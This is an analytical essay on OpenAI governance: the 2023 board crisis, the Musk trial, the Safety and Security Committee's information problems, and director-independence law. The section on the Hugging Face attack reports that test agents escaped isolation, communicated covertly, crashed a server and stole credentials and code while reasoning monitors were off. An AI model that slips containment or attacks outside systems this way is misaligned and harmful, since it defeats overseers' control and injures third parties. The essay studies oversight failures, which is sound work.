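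The theory explains why an investor without a vote had so much influence, but it explains the settlement less well. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, while Altman and Brockman did not get theirs back and investors received no voting seats. Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, although McCauley had testified that he seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, according to People Matters.

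The old board was probably not captured. It dismissed Altman, its chief executive, and defied its largest funder, which a captured board would not have done. The directors then gave way to a threat, but the independent ones had no shares to protect.

There is more reason to suspect the board that followed. Everyone on it except D'Angelo joined through the settlement or later, so Altman had helped shape the group that would supervise him. In March 2024 this board expressed full confidence in him, gave him back his board seat and added three directors with experience running or advising large organizations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the first new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, The Mendocino Voice reported. Taylor told the court that Altman had been forthright with the board. Both could be right, and neither statement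 shows how the directors would decide if safety and revenue conflicted.

### A dismissal that few people understood

The board caused many of its own troubles. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority but had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct did not require them to remove him. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

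Sutskever also testified that the other directors had rushed, lacked experience and relied on poor legal advice, according to WIRED. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he never found out what Altman had supposedly lied about.

The board's refusal to explain its decision helps explain why the letter was nearly unanimous. Money can explain why employees with a lot of shares wanted Altman back, but probably not why almost nobody took the board's side. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who would not say what he had done. McCauley testified that she and others heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup", a claim the board gave employees little information to answer.

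Giving more warning would have been risky, because Altman and Microsoft could have organized sooner. But the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation in secret and released it on Friday. They could also have agreed on a successor who would stand by the decision. Instead, OpenAI had three chief executives in three days, and the first replacement signed the letter against the board.

Better preparation might still have failed if enough employees had cared mainly about their shares. But the game suggests that the directors did not have to persuade everyone. If half the staff had stayed, the directors could reasonably have held firm.

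### The employees' case

The employees might also have been right to resist. They had spent years building OpenAI, many had joined because of its mission, and the directors had nearly destroyed the company in a weekend. In the letter, the employees told the directors that "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and rejected the idea that the company was moving too fast for safety.

Fan and Nguyen note that, besides Altman's return, the signatories wanted two new lead independent directors and suggested Taylor and Will Hurd. People who cared only about the share sale had no obvious need to ask for independent directors, although the request may simply have made the letter easier to sign.

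The number of signatures alone does not show that the employees were right. They knew less than the directors about Altman's dealings with the board. They also had money at stake, and it takes some courage to refuse to sign a letter that nearly every colleague has signed. Murati and Sutskever signed too, but their signatures cannot have meant that either of them thought Altman was honest.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but people outside the company could not threaten to leave. If directors can act only with the staff's approval, they cannot protect outsiders from something the staff want. The employees' resistance was understandable, and perhaps justified on this occasion, but staff resistance is not a reliable substitute for a board.

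Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and the board's poor explanation is partly why so many employees signed the letter. The directors might have survived either problem alone. The evidence cannot show how many signed for the money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the directors incompetent.

### What the Musk trial decided

Most of the sworn testimony about these events comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, but now runs a competitor. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves and others, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled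 On The Merits'*.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason, and an antitrust part remained unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

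The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, if Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken promises to him. Even then, they would not have had to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or why it took him back.

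David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and the court never determined whether Altman had done this.

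### Who could survive the same threat today

OpenAI's directors may now be in a stronger position, partly because the company is worth much more. If employees own a tenth of it, replacing their shares would have cost a new employer $8.6 billion at the 2023 valuation, but would cost $125 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. Hardly any company could afford that, so most employees would lose a great deal by leaving together.

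The same shares give employees more reason to fight for a chief executive whom investors like, and make some of them rich enough to quit without another job. One employee, Joshua Achiam, testified that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). A board that wanted to replace Altman would need an explanation it could publish immediately, a successor the senior researchers would work for, and enough cash to cover OpenAI's heavy losses until investors calmed down.

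The Safety and Security Committee has an easier task if it only wants to stop a release. In the game, staying was worth 40 to employees after Altman's dismissal. If staying were still worth 90 after a product delay, they would turn down an offer worth 60 from another company. The committee could probably withstand a staff revolt over a short delay if it gave clear reasons. A year-long pause just before a large share sale would be much more dangerous.

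Directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would face an additional problem if they tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust and could defeat it without a job offer from another company. Anthropic does have a large cash reserve, and its employees no longer need a private sale to find buyers for their stock. The trust's best chance would be to convince enough employees before the founders called a vote.

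## What part-time overseers can see: OpenAI's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model. But its members are part-time directors, and nearly everyone who builds and tests the models works for the company the committee oversees. If managers decide what the committee hears, they can influence most of what it does without having a vote or making threats.

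### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They examined how information separates formal authority from real authority, their terms for formal and real control.

In the model, an overseer and a manager choose among several projects. Some projects would be terrible for both, so neither wants to choose at random. Each tries to find out which project is best, and may fail. If the overseer succeeds, it picks the project it prefers. If only the manager succeeds, the manager proposes a project and the overseer approves it. If both fail, they do nothing.

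Suppose the overseer is informed 20 percent of the time and the manager 90 percent, independently of each other. The overseer decides for itself when it is informed. When only the manager is informed, which happens 72 percent of the time, the overseer approves the manager's choice. In the remaining 8 percent of cases, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The manager therefore chooses in 78 percent of the cases where something happens (72 out of 92), even though the overseer could legally overrule the manager every time.

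The harm depends on how far the overseer's and the manager's interests differ. Suppose the overseer's preferred project is worth 100 to the public. If the manager's preferred project is worth 70, the average result is about 70. If it is worth only 20, the average falls to about 34, even though the overseer is no less informed.

In this model, closer supervision gives managers less reason to study the projects, because they expect to lose the argument. If the overseer is informed 60 percent of the time but the manager also drops to being informed 60 percent of the time, neither knows enough in 16 percent of cases, twice as many as before.

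An overseer who knows nothing about a proposal should approve it only if the manager's proposals are good on average. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and releasing a safe one brings 10 units of benefit. Approving blindly makes sense only if releasing a dangerous one does less than 190 units of harm. If the harm could be greater, the overseer should refuse any proposal they don't understand. Managers who want approval will then have to provide evidence, so the right to refuse can also help the overseer get information.

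### Why a strict board may hear less

Managers can respond to a strict overseer by telling it less. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira examined this in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), where the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also gives the board more grounds to interfere. Shareholders can therefore sometimes do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive may tell it more.

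For example, suppose managers tell a harsh committee about 20 percent of safety problems, and it acts on all of them. They tell a friendly committee about 60 percent, and it acts on half. The friendly committee then deals with 30 percent of all problems, compared with 20 percent for the harsh one. But if a rule guaranteed that the harsh committee learned of half the problems, it would deal with 50 percent. The friendly committee also loses its advantage if it acts on less than a third of what it hears.

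Even if managers hide nothing, outsiders may find a company hard to understand. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American companies that had to add outside directors under new rules. Performance improved at companies where information was easy to get, and worsened where it was hard to get. They estimated this difficulty partly from how many stock analysts followed a company and how accurately those analysts forecast its profits.

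They measured financial performance, so their result does not show that outsiders make an AI company less safe. But when information takes longer to get, a part-time director can look into fewer questions. Suppose a director has 200 hours a year for the job. If a question about a retailer takes 5 hours to look into, the director can look into 40 of them. If a question about an AI model takes 50 hours, the director can look into only 4 and must rely on someone else for the rest.

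### What the committee can do

The SSC's powers appear in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI when the company restructured. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require changes, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission.

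The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives all the information the Group's board regularly gets, plus anything else it is given about safety and security.

These are strong rights, but the right to information covers only what managers share with OpenAI Group's board. If an engineer's warning never reaches that board, the memorandum does not require anyone to send it to Kolter.

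The scope of the approval right is also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security matters. A major release presumably counts, but a change to the computer network on which OpenAI tests an unreleased model might not, though it could matter as much.

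### Members, staff and money

OpenAI announced the committee's four members in September 2024: Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. All four were still on the Foundation's board in September 2026.

Paul Christiano joined the committee that month. He had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and had earlier led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4 percent risk over the next year, and a 15 percent risk over three years, that rapid progress in AI would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce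 the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano should need less help than most directors to tell whether a safety test was too easy. He also said he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance", which gives managers a reason to consult him. According to Adams and Ferreira's theory, he could then get information that a director who only criticized would not. But he is one person, and he said outsiders should judge AI companies by behavior they can verify. That presumably includes OpenAI's behavior after he joined.

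The committee's staff and budget are largely unknown. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation did not yet have a chief executive.

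The OpenAI Foundation could probably afford full-time investigators. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medicine, economic programs, AI resilience and communities. One percent of that sum would pay for 20 investigators at $500,000 each.

Under the agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the last word if the two disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* claimed that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the duty to provide staff falls on OpenAI Group. The company therefore has no clear right to deny the committee staff. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors probably have not insisted on getting it, and most of those directors also sit on the company's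 board.

In the meantime, the committee has to rely on OpenAI's own safety teams, which have been changing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in other teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Specialists might do the work better, but the committee could find it harder to get one overall judgement from people who do not also have a product to finish.

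### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and on many other occasions had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays may be the more encouraging part. A committee that approved whatever it received would have no reason to ask for more data. An overseer should also ask for more when it knows too little to approve a release, and managers apparently had to wait until they answered.

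However, *Not For Private Gain* still had no information on when or why the committee had used its authority. A three-day delay before a minor release would mean far less than a two-month delay before a flagship model. The lack of resistance is equally hard to interpret. Managers may have respected the committee's judgement, or they may have given way easily because it asked for little.

### Before the Hugging Face attack

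The most serious known failure came during testing, before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but according to Not For Private Gain, they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

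OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, one of its teams noticed that agents in separate tests were communicating. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the hacking tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, a few days before the attack.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about any of this. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether managers had told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it took part in the decisions that followed. If the committee had heard on June 27, it would have had about two weeks to ask for a halt.

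Warnings can easily get lost on their way to a board. Suppose they must pass from an engineer to a team leader, then to a senior manager, and finally to the committee. If each of the three passes on 60 percent of the warnings they know of, only about 22 percent reach the committee. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, since each person may honestly think the warnings they hold back are too minor to trouble a superior with.

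OpenAI's managers were not well informed either, and took a week to realize that their own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI has software that reads the reasoning its models write down as they work, but it acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Kolter could have received every document the managers had that weekend without learning that an attack was under way.

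In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither side is informed. Releases work roughly the same way, because a model stays in the laboratory until someone approves it. But a test that is already running continues until someone stops it. An uninformed committee can therefore delay a release, but it lets a dangerous test go on. Managers who want the committee to approve a release also have a reason to bring it evidence, which they need not do before restarting a test.

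The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development, so the committee probably had the authority to stop these tests. Its best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented the attack.

### After the attack

In late July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside an independent investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. It also slowed some of its training and promised better safeguards.

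These were substantial steps, but it is unclear how many of them the committee asked for. In September, Not For Private Gain was still calling on OpenAI to disclose what the committee had done, if anything. Overseeing the review could mean anything from reading a draft to questioning engineers and demanding changes.

Reviewing the agents' messages thoroughly would take more time than part-time directors have. At one message every ten seconds, reading 70,000 would take about 194 hours, or almost ten months for a director who gave the committee 20 hours a month. Search software would make this much faster, but the committee would then depend on whoever chose what to search for. It needs either its own staff or outside investigators it can trust.

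The committee also lacked a standard to judge the next model by. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, left the safeguards for the most dangerous models to be written later. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI classed its Astra model as having critical hacking capabilities before updating the framework. If the rules do not yet exist, managers propose the safeguards and the committee has nothing independent to compare them with.

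On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

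OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had encountered, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations, but if they are accurate, the state could not get the details it wanted even with subpoenas and a contractual right to regular meetings. The committee has better access than the state, but that access would help only if the committee had heard about the earlier incidents as they happened.

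The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the public should eventually learn more from these reports. None had appeared by September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. The memorandum does not require the reports to mention the committee, so OpenAI could publish one on time without saying when the committee intervened or what it knew about the attack.

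### Three researchers lose their jobs

An overseer can also learn from employees, either directly or through outside experts who talk to them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Common Dreams.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three dismissed employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of policy violations but gave no details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to the employees' contact with METR.

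Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on that investigation. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programs. She said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that company policy was changing during the investigation. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message,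 she reported it within minutes. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, which suggests that at least some information reached directors straight from staff.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. AI companies hold valuable secrets and cannot let each employee decide what to share. An outsider has only the researchers' detailed account and the company's general one, and both sides have an interest in how the dismissals look.

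The dismissals could still reduce what the committee hears. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If employees do not know what the three did wrong, they may avoid anything similar, including things the company would have allowed. In the earlier example, if caution led each of the three people in the chain to pass on 50 percent of warnings instead of 60, the committee would hear 12.5 percent of them instead of about 22 percent.

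The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organizations, although the organizations' access appeared much more restricted than Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

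### Two readings of the record

An optimist can point out that the committee has delayed models and gained a member who is openly worried about catastrophe, and that its chair, who does not sit on the company's board, could not recall it meeting any resistance. Even if the committee's work were going well, much of it would be invisible, because managers who expect difficult questions will fix problems before they ask for approval. The Hugging Face attack surprised the managers too, and no part-time committee could have watched every test.

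A pessimist can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that the committee controls much. The committee may judge well what managers bring to it, but managers decide what to bring unless a member already knows what to ask for. Kolter testified in May, the month OpenAI staff first noticed the agents communicating. He could have been truthful about the releases his committee reviewed while knowing nothing about the tests that were going wrong.

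The optimist has the better case on releases, where the committee seems to be more than a formality. The pessimist is more convincing on testing, because there is no public sign that the committee acted before the attack and no known rule that would have alerted it. This doesn't establish capture, since nobody has shown that managers hid the warnings, or that the committee knew about them and put the company's interests first. But a committee that depends on managers for its information could end up serving them without any member intending to.

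OpenAI could reduce that dependence fairly easily. It could automatically send every report of an escaped agent to Kolter and the managers at the same time, and let safety staff contact the committee without asking permission. It could also make hacking tests shut down whenever the monitoring software is not running, and keep them off until someone explains to the committee why they should restart.

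## Independent directors: what the legal tests measure and miss

Stock exchanges would usually let a company count both a venture capitalist whose firm owns its shares and a professor who is friends with its chief executive as independent directors. The venture capitalist may never have met the chief executive and may be quite willing to dismiss them, but may find it hard to vote against a product that would double the value of the venture firm's shares. The professor, whom the chief executive invited onto the board, has no shares to protect but may hate to disappoint a friend.

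In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), Delaware's Supreme Court wrote that judges must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" The court's answers matter for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations. Stock exchanges and courts mostly worry about managers or controlling owners who take advantage of the other shareholders. A board with a safety mission also needs directors who can resist the company's suppliers, its customers, and its shareholders as a whole.

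### The stock exchange test

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board itself decides who qualifies, by considering whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. But it cannot count a director as independent if they fail any of several fixed tests.

A director fails the independence test if they worked for the company at any time in the past three years, or if a close relative was one of its executives in that period. They also fail if they received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of those three years, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. If a director is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of another firm, payments between that firm and the company must not exceed 5 percent of the recipient's yearly revenue or $200,000,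 whichever is more. The New York Stock Exchange sets this limit at 2 percent or $1 million.

Neither exchange bars directors from counting as independent just because they own stock, even a lot of it. This makes sense if the main danger is managers wasting money, since large shareholders lose the most from that, but much less sense if the danger is directors releasing an unsafe product to please shareholders. Federal rules for audit committees are stricter and exclude people who control the company or take consulting fees from it, but an audit committee's main job is to check the accounts.

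Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. It exempts controlled companies from the rules requiring a majority of independent directors and independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. They must still have an independent audit committee. The usual justification is that a controlling owner can choose the directors anyway and has enough money at stake to monitor the managers.

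### Four Delaware cases

To decide whether a director is independent, Delaware judges look at the director's relationship with a particular person and ask whether the director could decide a particular matter fairly. They have no fixed list of disqualifying relationships. The question often comes up when a shareholder sues executives on the company's behalf. The shareholder must normally first ask the board to bring the lawsuit, but can skip this step if at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially.

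In *Beam v. Stewart*, a shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue Stewart over her personal stock trading, which had damaged the company's reputation. One director had attended the same wedding reception as Stewart, and a magazine had described the two women as close friends. The court found this insufficient to challenge the director's independence. The shareholder needed facts suggesting that the director would rather risk her own reputation than her relationship with Stewart.

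*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003) came out the other way. Shareholders accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the case, and they recommended dropping it. But one of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had once taught one of them. Another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and was considering giving more. The judge, Leo Strine, refused to accept the professors' recommendation, although neither needed the donors' money to keep his job.

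The two cases came out differently largely because the burden of proof differed. Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence, while the shareholder in Stewart had to show reasons to doubt the directors' independence. The Oracle defendants later won on the merits, so the doubts about the committee did not mean the defendants had done anything wrong.

*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) concerned the games company Zynga, whose founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders sold stock shortly before its price collapsed. One director and her husband co-owned a private plane with Pincus. The Delaware Supreme Court thought people would share a plane only with someone they were very close to, so it doubted that she could judge him impartially. It also doubted the impartiality of two venture capitalists on the board, partly because Zynga had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

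In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case that followed three deaths from Blue Bell Creameries' contaminated ice cream, the court considered whether the director W. J. Rankin was independent of Paul Kruse, the chief executive. Rankin had started at the company as an assistant to a member of the Kruse family, which ran it, and had risen to become its finance chief. The family had also helped raise money for a college building, which the college named after him. Rankin had once voted to take the chairman's job away from Kruse, but the court thought he would find it much harder to sue him. A director's independence on one vote is therefore weak evidence of independence on a harder one.

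### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025, after several companies had moved their legal home out of the state or threatened to. The law narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder and gave the exchange test much more weight in court.

When a listed company makes a deal in which its chief executive has a personal interest, judges must now presume that a director can judge the deal impartially if the board has found that the director meets the exchange's test. The presumption doesn't cover a director who is a party to the deal. If the deal involves a controlling stockholder, the board must also apply the exchange's criteria to the director's relationship with that stockholder. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Showing that an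 interested person nominated or elected the director is not enough on its own.

SB 21 also limited the company records shareholders can inspect, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Friendships and favors are more likely to appear in emails, so shareholders will find it harder to get the stronger evidence they now need.

In *Sandys*, the court treated failing the exchange test as a reason to doubt a director's independence. That is sensible, because the test's fixed limits catch fairly obvious ties. Passing is much less informative, because a director can pass while co-owning an airplane with the chief executive. The airplane might still be enough to overcome the new presumption, but shareholders would find it harder to win a case like *Oracle*, which was built on old teaching relationships and donations to the directors' employer.

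Supporters of SB 21 wanted directors and buyers to know in advance whether a deal would stand. That was a reasonable aim, because under the older cases a company could choose directors in good faith and learn years later that a judge considered them too friendly to count as independent. Shareholders challenged the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally reduced the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery and could not apply the new rules to earlier deals. The state's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in early 2026. Its ruling addressed constitutional questions, so later cases will have to settle how much evidence counts as substantial.

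The presumption covers Anthropic's directors now that the company is listed on a stock exchange, and would cover OpenAI Group's directors if OpenAI went public. It applies to conflicts of interest, such as a contract with a company that a director partly owns, but does not make a careless safety decision lawful.

### The ties that researchers counted

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tested whether informal ties between directors and chief executives matter. They studied 100 of the largest American companies between 1996 and 2005, and looked for what directors shared with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region or an academic field. They classed a director with at least two such links as socially dependent.

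Hwang and Kim found that 87 percent of the boards they studied were independent by the usual definition, but only 62 percent were when they also stopped counting socially dependent directors as independent. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace them after bad results.

These are correlations, and friendship is only one possible explanation. A chief executive and a director may come from the same industry because the company needs people who understand that industry, and companies that need rare expertise may also have to pay more for it. Hwang and Kim did not observe whether any two people liked each other, or had even met.

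Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate came closer to showing cause and effect in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). They mapped connections, such as shared employers, universities, clubs and charities, between directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors who had such ties to them. Companies with more ties also made more acquisitions that lowered their own value.

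A badly run company might both choose friendly directors and make poor acquisitions, without one causing the other. Fracassi and Tate therefore studied directors' deaths and retirements, which changed the number of ties between the board and the chief executive for reasons that usually had little to do with the company's prospects. They found that these ties reduced the company's value, especially where shareholders had few other protections. This is fairly good evidence that the effect is causal, although some directors choose when to retire, and companies choose the replacements.

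In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy studied which independent directors companies choose by looking at stock analysts who had joined the boards of companies they used to write about. The analysts' old recommendations were an unusually clear record of what they had thought of the company before it appointed them. Of these recommendations, 82 percent were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with about 57 percent for other analysts. The appointed analysts had also been worse at their old job than their peers.

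The result is good evidence of selection, because the analysts wrote the recommendations before they became directors. It does not show how they voted afterward, and few directors are former analysts. Still, a company could fill its board with sincere admirers who have no ties that an exchange or a judge would notice.

All three studies examined ties to managers and measured financial results, so they don't measure how much a director's friendship with an investor weakens oversight of safety. The same reluctance to upset a friend or benefactor probably affects directors with ties to investors, but we can only guess how much.

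### The business ties of OpenAI's directors

OpenAI Group is not listed yet, so its independence rule comes from its agreement with California's attorney general. Most of its directors must be non-employees who the board determines have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The wording is stricter than Nasdaq's because it disqualifies directors for relationships that merely could affect their judgement. But it sets no fixed limit on payments, and the directors decide whether their own colleagues qualify, so a director who questions a colleague's business interests may soon have to defend their own.

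Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The details below come from its review and from *OpenAI Report Card*, both written by critics of the restructuring.

| Director | Business tie | OpenAI's position | What the tie does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models and is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" | Called him independent in 2025 | That Sierra gets favorable terms |
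| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; owns equity in the chip company Cerebras | Called him independent in 2025 | That he influenced OpenAI's contract with Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund | Called him independent in 2025 | That the fund profits from OpenAI's decisions in particular |
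| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No published finding by September 2026 | That Nubank could not switch to another supplier |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | No published finding by September 2026 | That BNY could not switch to another supplier |
| Sam Altman | Holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI | Does not count as independent, because he is the chief executive | That OpenAI paid any of them too much |

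OpenAI Group's board has nine members. If only employees fail the test, eight of the nine are independent. If every tie in the table disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would be independent, two short of a majority. The second standard is probably too strict, because directors need to know something about technology or finance to be useful, and people who do tend to have interests there. But the board has not published its reasons for accepting any of these ties. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement and asked it to disclose which directors it considers independent and by what standard.

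An exchange listing would add fixed limits, though they might not exclude anyone. Nasdaq's limit is 5 percent of the recipient's revenue. Nubank and BNY pay OpenAI, so their limit would be based on OpenAI's revenue and would be about $2 billion a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Each bank could pay OpenAI almost that much every year without its chief executive failing this part of the test.

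The size of the payments is also a poor guide to what a customer's chief executive has to lose. Taylor still ran Sierra while chairing OpenAI in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. A company that builds its product on OpenAI's models may depend on them heavily, even if its payments are tiny relative to OpenAI's revenue. It might want each new model quickly, to stay ahead of its competitors. But it would also suffer if the model misbehaved with its clients, so Taylor's business interests would not necessarily make him vote for an early release.

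D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras is a more awkward case, partly because he sits on the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Report Card* reported that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Nasdaq's payment limit applies to a director who runs or controls the supplier, not to one who only owns some of its shares. D'Angelo could therefore satisfy that test however much OpenAI paid Cerebras, although the board would still have to consider his stake when judging his independence overall. A Delaware court would consider how large the stake was compared with the rest of his wealth.

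*OpenAI Report Card* describes the contract as part of a pattern of self-dealing. OpenAI does need chips from several suppliers, and the critics do not show that Cerebras charged too much. D'Angelo was already running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so his business with OpenAI did not make him obedient then. But he cast that vote before the Cerebras contract, and a long pause in OpenAI's work could now hurt a supplier he partly owns. The simplest remedy would be for him to sell the shares, or for OpenAI to explain how it handles the conflict. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy.

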